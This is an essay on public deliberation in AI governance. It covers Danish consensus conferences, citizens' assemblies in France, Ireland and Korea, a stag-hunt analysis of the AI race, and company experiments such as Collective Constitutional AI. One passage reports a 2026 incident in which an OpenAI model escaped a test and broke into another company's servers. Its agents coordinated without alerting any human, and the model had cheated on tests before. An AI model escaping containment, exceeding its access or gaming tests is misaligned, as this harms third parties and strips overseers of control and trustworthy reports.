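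The panel's power to choose its questions and witnesses only partly addresses this, since members can't ask for an expert they have never heard of. Open disagreement among the experts worked better in 2003. Blok found that general moral objections from the conservationist and the member of the Council of Ethics were easy to dismiss as vague. The most influential critics were the sociologist and one of the natural scientists, who both understood the economists' methods well enough to challenge them in detail. Some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report, which could mean that she had the best arguments or that one good speaker can sway a small group.

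Critics also complain that the search for consensus hides disagreement. The science scholars Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne ask why a consensus should be more useful to politicians than a clear account of where people differ. The appointed members of Denmark's Council of Ethics were also supposed to seek agreement, but they often couldn't reach it and reported their disagreements instead.

Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, replies that the panel's consensus comes from discussion, not majority vote or bargaining. Blok adds that the events could just as well be called "expert dissent conferences", because they bring disputes between experts into the open. But the conferences don't reveal disputes among the lay members, who write the report in private. Blok found no records of their discussions, so outsiders can't tell whether everyone was convinced or a few tired members gave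 in on the last night. Privacy does make it easier for members to change their minds, so a good compromise would be to keep the discussions private but let any member add a dissent to the report.

A panel of 14 is also so small that it will often have nobody from a sizeable minority, as the arithmetic on lotteries showed. Defenders of the format say that members are meant to represent public values rather than be a statistical sample, and that they can weigh those values fairly because they have no political or professional interest in the subject. The Open University explains that this assumes members' basic values stay the same during the process, though their knowledge and opinions may change. It also warns that values are hard to tell apart from opinions and hard to measure over time.

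A stronger reply is to hold several panels and see whether they agree. The Board tried something similar in 2009 with World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy on the same day, at a cost of about $900 each. To make the results comparable, the organisers had to write the same questions for everyone, so participants could no longer set the agenda, which was the most distinctive feature of the original format. A single panel is good at finding questions and objections that experts have missed, but it can't show how many people share them.

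### How the Board lost its public status

The Board's position was always less secure than it looked from abroad. In his New Year's speech in 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked state-appointed experts as "arbiters of taste" who stifled popular debate. Three weeks later, his government published a list of committees it meant to close, including the Board. This was odd, because the Board existed to give non-experts a voice, but its critics could still portray its staff as another group of experts, whose field was public debate.

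The Board survived, but its annual grant fell from about 13 million kroner around 2001 to about 10 million a decade later. Horst and Irwin reported in 2010 that the Board had not held a consensus conference since 2005 and had no plans for another. In November 2011 a new centre-left government abolished the Board as a public body. The staff continued their work in a private foundation they set up in June 2012.

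A right-wing government had threatened to close the Board and a left-wing one finally did, so ordinary party politics can't fully explain the closure. PACITA points to a gradual loss of demand. Danish politics had divided into two firm blocs, and parties that could count on a majority within their own bloc had less use for advice on finding common ground. They asked the Board for far fewer hearings. Parliament had never been required to consult a lay panel before making a decision, so closing the Board took no legal right away from anyone.

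The foundation is safer in one way, because politicians can't abolish it. But it lost the grant that had provided about half of the Board's income, and it expected to rely mostly on projects paid for by clients. It also lost its automatic connection to Parliament. PACITA notes that the foundation would need strict rules to stay independent of its paying clients.

### What an AI developer could copy

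An AI developer could easily afford a consensus conference. A typical European one cost about $290,000, less than 0.3% of a $100 million training budget, and the panel met for only seven or eight days. If the developer started planning when it first considered reserving computing power for a new model, the panel could report before the developer signed the contract.

A panel on an AI system should copy the features that gave Danish panels some independence. An outside body would recruit the members and appoint a planning committee that included serious critics. The panel would write its own questions, choose its witnesses and publish its report without the company's approval, and the company could correct only factual errors. The 2003 conference suggests that the critics need to know the technical details. For a training run, the critics might be independent evaluators or former employees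 who can tell when a company's safety argument is weak. The briefing should also avoid assuming that someone will build the model anyway, because a panel that starts from that assumption will probably give another qualified approval.

The relationship with Parliament is much harder to copy. In Denmark, one body organised the conference, another received the report, and neither was selling the technology. If an AI company ran its own panel, it would pay for the process, choose the subject, receive the report and decide how to respond. Journalists would have better reason to suspect a public relations exercise than they did in Britain in 1994.

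The company could ask an existing parliamentary technology office to run the conference and present the results to legislators. That would attract attention and make the report harder to suppress. But most legislatures have no power to approve or stop a training run, so they could do little more than pressure the company. Even the Danish parliament, which did have power over environmental policy, ignored the 2003 panel because the government had already made up its mind. A developer that has already bought its chips has largely made up its mind too.

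## Convening a citizens' assembly

Denmark's lay panels could send their reports to Parliament, but nobody had to reply. A citizens' assembly usually starts with an official mandate, which sets out the question and what the government or parliament will do with the answer. It is also larger than a consensus conference and lasts much longer. In a 2020 review, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, found that assemblies averaged about 90 members and 19 days of meetings, spread over 11 months. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, cites the OECD's count of almost 600 assemblies worldwide by November 2021, although that figure includes many smaller panels.

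A larger group makes votes more reliable. Suppose 60% of the public supports a proposal and 40% opposes it. A random panel of 14 has about a 15% chance of containing a majority against the proposal and a 16% chance of a tie. With 100 members, the chance of a majority against it falls below 2%. If an assembly of that size ends up opposing the proposal, the discussion is a more likely explanation than an unrepresentative sample.

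The extra months also help. Members argue with their families between weekends and come back with new questions, and the organisers have time to find someone who can answer them.

### From the mandate to the reply

Most national assemblies go through the same phases. The times below are rough, and some of the early phases overlap.

| Phase | What happens | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | A government or parliament writes the question and says how it will respond | 1 to 3 months |
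| Preparation | Organisers hire facilitators, and an advisory group of people who disagree with one another checks the briefing and the list of speakers | 2 to 4 months |
| Recruitment | Organisers invite thousands of people and draw the members by lottery | 2 to 3 months |
| Learning | Members question experts, campaigners and people with direct experience | 2 or 3 weekends |
| Deliberation | Members compare the options in small groups, where facilitators make sure everyone gets to speak | 2 or 3 weekends |
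| Recommendations | Members draft proposals, amend them and vote, often in secret | 1 or 2 weekends |
| Reply | The government or parliament says what it will do about each proposal | 3 to 12 months |

The cost of a citizens' assembly varies widely. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members and met over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. The French climate convention of 2019–20 cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 for each of its 150 members. Part of the money covers travel, childcare and a daily allowance, which make people on low incomes more likely to come. Even the French convention cost only a few percent as much as developing a frontier model.

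Governments sometimes squeeze all this into a few weeks. In 2026 South Korea's parliament held a public deliberation on climate law. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, describes it as a survey of 10,000 people, two weeks of study at home and a four-day forum. The committee in charge began work in February, and a court had ordered parliament to finish the law by the end of that month.

### Counting the French proposals

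President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had started over a fuel tax. The prime minister asked its 150 members how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They could not debate the target. They met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, with lawyers helping to turn ideas into legal text.

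President Macron had promised to submit the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. In June 2020 he rejected three of them, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on large dividends, and said he accepted the other 146. The government then weakened or dropped many of those.

People still disagree about how many of the assembly's proposals the French government adopted. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies on AI, puts the figure at more than 60%. The French environmental news site Reporterre found in March 2021 that the government had adopted only 10% unchanged, altered or weakened another 37%, and rejected 53%.

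Much of the gap comes from what people count as adopted. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train takes under four hours. The resulting law set the limit at two and a half hours and in practice stopped flights on only three routes. Someone could count that proposal as adopted, not adopted or half adopted. If we count every altered proposal as adopted, Reporterre's figure rises from 10% to 47%.

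The date matters too, because Reporterre did its count before parliament passed the main climate law in July 2021. Ministers also tend to count bills still in progress and measures they were planning anyway. A simple count treats every proposal as equal, so a new label on products counts as much as making owners renovate millions of homes. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals.

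### Ireland's referendum on abortion

Ireland's constitution had banned almost all abortions since 1983, and only a referendum could change it. Politicians had avoided the subject for years. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, and asked it to consider five subjects, starting with abortion.

The members spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% of members who voted said the ban should not stay as it was, and 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then spent several months on the report and recommended something similar, with a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66% of voters in the referendum chose to remove the ban, and the 12-week rule became law that December.

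Irish opinion had been shifting for years, so the ban might have ended even without the assembly. But many politicians had expected a more cautious result, and the assembly showed them that a cross-section of the country, after hearing both sides, would go further than they had dared to propose.

The Irish assembly had some advantages over the French one. It dealt with one decision at a time, a parliamentary committee was waiting for its report, and a referendum produces a clear yes or no. In France, Macron had made a personal promise about 149 measures that affected much of the economy, and he had no legal obligation to keep it.

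Irish assemblies have also had plenty of failures. The same 99 people recommended fixed terms for parliament, which were never introduced. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that originated in a later assembly, although the government had changed the wording before the vote. A lottery can produce a good sample of the public, but after months of study the assembly's members are no longer typical, and everyone else still has to be persuaded.

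France and Ireland held the best-known assemblies, but the OECD's 2020 review collected nearly 300 cases and had information on what happened afterwards for 55 of them. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these 55 cases, and all the recommendations in 36%. That is better than the Danish record would suggest. But the 55 may not be representative, because organisers with good news are more likely to report it. Many also concerned local matters such as town planning, where an authority can agree without upsetting powerful companies.

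### Assemblies on AI

Britain's People's Panel on AI met in autumn 2023, during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, a nonprofit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, recruited 11 people by lottery. They attended public events in London and then wrote recommendations, including a global AI body that includes citizens and support for people whose jobs change. With 11 members and less than a week, the panel was closer to a very quick consensus conference than to an assembly. The government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to respond to it.

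Between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers, its government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends and asked them what they wanted from AI in the EU. Their report was balanced, treating AI as a useful tool that people must keep under control. The panel's timing was poor, because EU negotiators had settled the AI Act in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting.

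In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva and a company called Demoscan. According to the centre's report, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and selected 40 at random to deliberate. The members made 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control, and wanted AI to remain a "good servant". The organisers offer the report as a guide for policymakers, who are not obliged to act on it.

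South Korea's project in the autumn of 2026 was larger and much closer to government. According to Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026), a presidential committee selected 200 people aged 15 or over by calling random telephone numbers. It asked them what a "basic society", one that guarantees everyone a decent minimum of income and services, should look like in the era of AI. The committee reserved half the seats for people aged 15 to 34 because they will live with the effects for longest. That group makes up only about a quarter of Koreans aged 15 or over, so its members were roughly three times as likely to get a seat as older people.

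Members were to study for ten days and then meet for two days, on 19 and 20 September. They would decide which issues the government should deal with, rather than choose between two sides. A group of 20 members and 20 experts would turn the results into detailed policies and submit them in November. Giving members half the places in this group is a good idea, because proposals often change a great deal during drafting. But two days is very little time to cover jobs, income, public services and how to pay for them, and the committee's name suggests that it was hoping for a particular answer.

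The organisers of all four exercises asked how society should use AI, govern it or adapt to it. They did not ask members about a particular training run, and no developer had promised to wait for the results.

Learning about AI changes people's views of it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a Deliberative Poll on whether public authorities should use AI in deciding where refugees settle, who gets help finding work, and who gets parole. In such a poll, a random sample answers questions before and after learning about and discussing the topic. Compared with a control group, participants became more supportive of these uses overall. The same may not happen with frontier models, because a tool for placing refugees has a clear purpose and limited risks. But the result shows that an assembly's conclusions can depend heavily on who writes its briefing.

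### What an assembly is fit to decide

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another AI company's servers. Tang (2026) writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that hundreds of the model's agents worked together and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI admitted in its report afterwards that cheating had happened before. This time it came to light only because an outside company was harmed.

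An assembly would have been useless in the first few days. Security engineers had to work quickly to read the agents' logs, find out how the agents got in and shut them down. Those logs could also have contained passwords or attack methods that nobody should share with 100 members of the public. An attack can be over in hours. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can reconvene fast enough to match the pace of technology, but that may only be true of slower decisions, such as one due in a month.

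The incident raised other questions that people can answer without engineering expertise, such as whether a company should have to tell the public when a model cheats in a test, and what it should have to stop doing until outsiders have investigated. An assembly could answer these beforehand, and officials or company staff would then act within the limits it had set. The assembly could meet again afterwards to judge whether they had stayed within those limits.

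Acceptable risk is a similar case. Tang quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the odds of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Ordinary people have no good way to check that number, and experts disagree widely about it. But a computer science degree doesn't help anyone decide whether a 10% or even a 1% risk is worth taking, or what benefits would justify it. Specialists should estimate the risk and explain how unsure they are, and an assembly can then say how much risk is too much and what the technology should be for.

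In practice the two jobs overlap. Experts make value judgments when they choose which dangers to measure, and members need some technical knowledge to notice this. An assembly must also decide what happens when the experts can't agree on an estimate. For example, it could require the developer to wait if a third of the evaluators think the risk is above the limit.

### Who should call the assembly

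A developer could convene an assembly faster than anyone else. It knows when it will commit the computing power, it can afford the cost and it can promise to obey the result. Landemore suggests that the heads of AI companies may now be better placed than elected leaders to start a worldwide discussion. But, as with a lay panel, the developer would be running an inquiry into a product it wants to sell. Critics writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute call lotteries and deliberation the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and point out that AI labs now fund research inspired by these ideas. A company may well prefer a polite assembly to a union or a protest movement, because an assembly disbands when its work is done.

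Landemore says only public authorities can offer an assembly official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. According to Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay*, Korea created a permanent climate assembly by law in 2026, and the national climate commission must consider its proposals. Denmark's panels never had this legal right to a hearing. The Korean assembly has 200 members, 20 of whom have a planning role, according to the Korea Climate Citizens' Assembly Moderator Archive, which is kept by one of its moderators. But a government that wants its own companies to win also has a stake in what an assembly concludes, and it represents only one country.

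An independent body, such as a university or a charity, has less to gain from any particular result and can include critics whom a company or a ministry would leave out. However, nobody has to act on its assembly's recommendations. The Global Assembly of 2021, for example, presented its declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow but had no formal role in the negotiations.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper option, in which an independent expert group would get a budget to commission discussions of AI from existing assemblies. For instance, it could pay a standing climate assembly to look at AI's effects on the environment. Korea's climate assembly may do something like this without being paid, since AI and data centres are already among the subjects proposed to it.

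For a training run, it is probably best for an independent body to choose the members and run the meetings, and for the developer, or preferably a regulator, to commit in writing before the first meeting to what it will do with the result.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Landemore (2023), writing in *Fortune* with Andrew Sorota and Tang, argued that a global assembly on AI would set a precedent for other worldwide problems such as climate justice. Landemore later hoped that a permanent assembly would be launched at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

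In September 2026, Landemore and Tang gave the idea a new purpose. Amodei and Altman had just said that frontier AI development should slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't slow down even if they agree to, because their race with each other is part of a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the international race as their main argument against binding rules at home, and they would lose that excuse if it ended.

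Landemore and Tang say this race is a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only for fear that someone else will do it first. Many people instead think of such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

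In their version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Made-up scores show how this works. Each number is what "we" get from the result.

| | The other side slows down | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose we think the other side will slow down with probability q. Slowing down is then worth 4q to us on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so slowing down is better if q is more than two-thirds. Neither side has to be forced to slow down, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will.

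Cooperation gets harder with more players, because one defector makes the hunt fail. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9^5), so we would race even though each rival is very likely to keep its word. At 95% each, the chance rises to 77% and we would slow down.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments in the AI race need assurance, and that they can have it without putting AI under a single world authority. That assurance requires both verification and a witness all sides can believe. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators lasting access to their systems. But these evaluators work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against limits the companies set. Rival companies have little reason to trust this arrangement, and rival governments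 have even less. Landemore and Tang propose their global assembly as the witness, since it would be independent of the competing companies and governments.

### Does this answer the race objection?

The usual objection to consulting people before training is that a company that pauses to do so will lose to a rival that doesn't. Tang partly agrees, writing that if companies rely on voluntary promises alone, "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead".

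A single developer can hold an assembly without falling far behind its competitors, because it doesn't have to stop work. A company with a six-month lead that paused for an eight-month assembly would end up about two months behind. If it held the assembly while training its previous model, or while a data centre was under construction, it would lose almost no time. It would lose much more if the members said no and the company obeyed. Competition is therefore a serious obstacle to giving members a veto, but it doesn't justify failing to consult them.

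Landemore and Tang's proposal is meant to remove that obstacle by getting everyone to slow down together. Its success depends first on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3q + 2 on average. That is more than the 4q from slowing down, even if we are certain that the other side will slow down. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness could fix, because each side would use the assurance to get ahead.

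President Trump talks as if he is playing this second game. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that when reporters asked him about calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Suppose that winning is worth 5 if all goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is r. The average value of winning is then 5 − 15r, which is less than 4 once r is above about 7%. With these scores, somebody who believes Hubinger's estimate is in a stag hunt, while somebody who thinks the danger is 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about how dangerous the models are could therefore matter as much as evidence about who is cheating.

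Even in a stag hunt, it isn't clear how much an assembly would add. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre or tell whether a company was hiding a model, so they would depend on the evaluators. They could make the evaluators more believable by choosing them and setting the limits, instead of leaving both jobs to the companies. But the governments would still have to let the evaluators in. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in 1987, each relied on its own inspectors, stationed outside one of the other's missile factories, and neither asked for a neutral witness.

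An assembly might do more to persuade the public than governments. If people from China, the United States and a hundred other countries had studied the evidence together and asked for a slowdown, a politician would find it harder to claim that the other side's people want to race. This works only if the members can speak freely, which is doubtful for anyone returning to an authoritarian state.

Tang answers the objection by proposing shared rules like the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the gases destroying the ozone layer. She argues that investors made companies change their refrigerants only after the treaty had set an end date. The example is encouraging because the treaty worked. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Landemore has suggested similar penalties for countries that reject a global agreement on AI,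 such as losing access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. But chemical companies could sell a substitute for the old gases, while a company that stops training more powerful models has nothing equivalent to sell. The countries that would have to impose the penalties also include those competing to build those models.

The proposal therefore only partly answers the race objection. It shows that a slowdown needn't depend on force, and it identifies a weakness in evaluators who work by arrangement with the companies. But it can't help if the leading governments would rather win than slow down together, and a global assembly would take many months to set up.

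### The campaign for a Citizens' Track

A separate campaign is trying to connect assemblies to the UN, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The campaigners want a "Citizens' Track", a permanent way for ordinary people's views to reach these meetings. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that without one, decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and may provoke a public backlash.

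Authors from the University of Sheffield, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation published a white paper on 6 July to coincide with the opening of the Dialogue (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Connected by Data (2026) also launched a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI.

Under the plan, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a global deliberation would feed into the UN's meetings. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists dozens of supporting organisations. It also lists a series of workshops in September 2026, including one in San Francisco, to design a toolkit for groups that want to run an assembly. Connected by Data is acting as the secretariat until the campaign finds a permanent one. Davies (2026) explains in *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*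 that the organisers are now aiming at the next Dialogue and at an AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

The local assemblies would let people discuss AI where they already know something about it, such as in their own schools and hospitals, and wouldn't need anyone's permission. They would influence frontier models much less directly. The UN Dialogue is a forum for governments and others and can't license or stop a training run, so a village assembly's recommendation would have to pass through a global report, a UN meeting and a national government before it reached a developer.

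## Asking thousands of people online: the AI companies' experiments

The results of an online alignment assembly reach the developer much more directly, because the developer usually runs it and can train a model on the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked the public about their AI models since 2023, and some of these exercises reached far more people than any in-person assembly could.

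### From seed statements to a ranked list

The best-known experiment used Polis, free software that became famous in 2015, when Taiwanese officials and volunteer programmers used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. A Polis discussion usually works like this:

1. The organisers write some "seed statements" to show people what kind of statement they want, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible".
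2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for other people to vote on.
3. Moderators remove duplicates, nonsense and abuse.
4. The software sorts participants into groups according to how they voted.
5. It scores each statement by how much support it has in every group, and ranks them.

Participants can't reply to one another. This stops arguments from turning nasty, but it also means nobody has to defend a view or hear the reasons for someone else's.

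The software forms the groups by placing everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then dividing the map into clusters. It doesn't use anyone's age, race or party, so the members of a group may have little in common except their answers.

Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2), counting a "pass" as a vote. It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 matter only when few people have voted. If only two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agree, the estimate is 75% rather than 100%, because two people are weak evidence about the rest of the group.

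Suppose 1,000 people form a group of 800 and a group of 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Share of all votes | Polis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 720 agree (90%) | 40 agree (20%) | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 520 agree (65%) | 130 agree (65%) | 65% | 521/802 × 131/202 = 0.42 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote, but statement B wins easily under the Polis rule, because most of the smaller group didn't support A. The rule is meant to stop a majority from getting its way on everything.

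It protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own group. Ten disabled people in a sample of 1,000 might agree about accessibility and still be scattered among larger groups.

A group's size also doesn't affect its influence, so people have a reason to organise. If 50 participants coordinated their votes and the software put them in a separate group, any statement they all opposed would score at most about 0.02 (1/52). The risk is greater when anyone can join than when the organisers recruit a sample.

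Finally, the rule favours statements that are hard to disagree with. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest, so "The AI should be honest" will do well, although it gives a developer no guidance for cases where honesty hurts someone.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a list of short principles, which its staff had compiled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that this training method appealed to it because written principles could steer a model's behaviour directly. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe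 it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly balanced by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race, because the company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but it excluded some of the people with the least influence over AI.

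Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which presupposed that there would be a chatbot.

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators then cut the list to 275, so a typical participant voted on only about one in seven of the remaining statements.

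The moderators removed duplicates, insults and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect. For example, they deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. By the same reasoning, they would have removed a request not to train the chatbot at all.

The software found two groups, which agreed with each other more often than not. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation in AI might transcend party divisions. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. For example, two people can both want an "unbiased" chatbot and have opposite ideas of what bias is.

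Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers selected the 95 highest-scoring public statements to match. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups (0.85 × 0.85). Because support within a group cannot exceed 100%, every selected statement had at least 72% support in each group, by the software's estimate.

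Three researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The team tried to change as little as possible, but nobody asked the participants to approve the final text.

### Training a model on the public's rules

In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an AI model judges which fits a principle better. Developers use many of these judgments to train the chatbot to give the kind of response judged the better fit.

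Huang and colleagues trained one model, which they call the Public model, on the public's constitution and another, the Standard model, on Anthropic's. They kept everything else about the training the same, including the data, the number of steps and the random seeds, so that the constitutions would be the only deliberate difference.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on being impartial, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

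The models performed almost equally well on tests of ability. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, which measure how often people preferred one model to another, with Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
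| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Raters slightly preferred the Standard model on harmlessness, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The 22-point gap means they would choose it in about 53% of comparisons.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test made up of questions that the given information can't settle, to check whether the models relied on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased on all nine subjects tested, including age, race and religion. The improvement was larger than usual for disability, which fits the public's request for a chatbot that adapts to people with disabilities. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

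The researchers also tested how closely each model's answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans with different politics. Although the Public model followed the public's rules, its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, by two or three percentage points. This is probably because people had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

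The Public model was more likely than the Standard model to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

These examples suggest that the public's rules changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers could not directly measure how well the model followed them. They also left the model to decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hardest part of writing a constitution. Huang and colleagues warn that their work doesn't cover public input into how companies are run, and that it could do harm by distracting people from such input.

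### What became of the public's constitution

The Public model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt its constitution for Claude. But in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. So the public changed a product that millions of people used, though only slightly. The principle also came from the part of the public's constitution that Anthropic could adopt while giving up the least.

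In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It names "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 15 named outsiders, two of them Catholic clergy. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from experts and earlier versions of Claude, and would probably consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology in future, but it did not mention consulting the public.

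Anthropic changed the format because it thought a model that understands why a rule exists would cope better with situations nobody foresaw. However, the results of a Polis exercise are harder to use in the new format. The public can vote on 275 one-sentence rules, and a developer can paste the winners into a list. Nobody can assemble a long, connected argument that way. Members of a citizens' assembly could read such a document and propose amendments, but that would take weeks instead of minutes.

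### OpenAI's grants and its rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI began by paying other people to experiment. In May 2023 it announced ten grants of $100,000 each for "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams applied.

Generative Social Choice, one of the winning projects, used a language model to write a small set of statements that represented the main opinions in proportion to how many participants held them. If the set has five statements, any like-minded fifth of the participants should get one that represents their view. This is almost the opposite of Polis, which looks for statements that every group can accept. Generative Social Choice gives a developer a better picture of disagreement, but the developer then has to decide what to do about it.

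When OpenAI reviewed the projects in January 2024, it reported that people's views had often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Such changes complicate any attempt to record public opinion and train a model on it. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products.

OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023 on a pilot in which Americans ranked the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the ranking was meant to inform the tests that models undergo and the criteria for releasing them. The pilot came closer than most of the experiments to asking when a company should stop, although the developer would already have trained the model by the time those tests and criteria applied.

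The new team's main study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), came out in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged a chatbot's behaviour in cases where reasonable people might disagree. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

OpenAI wanted to compare participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It gave the document to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. Participants weren't asked to read the document themselves. The model's rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. The biggest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

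The 80% figure partly measures how GPT-5 interprets the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation. Another model might have produced a different figure from the same rules and people.

Researchers and AI models then drafted changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one they adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician or party. The change clarified the rule without altering it much.

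OpenAI declined two larger changes that many participants wanted. Many favoured letting the model tailor political content more closely to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought this could help someone manipulate voters on a huge scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. This was in line with OpenAI's earlier position, according to OwnYourAI, but the company postponed the change until it had done more research and product work.

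The decision on political content was probably right, and it shows a weakness of this kind of survey. Each participant judged one response to one user, and a persuasive message for one voter seems harmless. The danger comes from sending a different message to each of ten million voters, which a participant ranking four responses would not see. A question about training a frontier model would have the same problem, because most of the risk comes from what the model might do across the whole world rather than in any single conversation.

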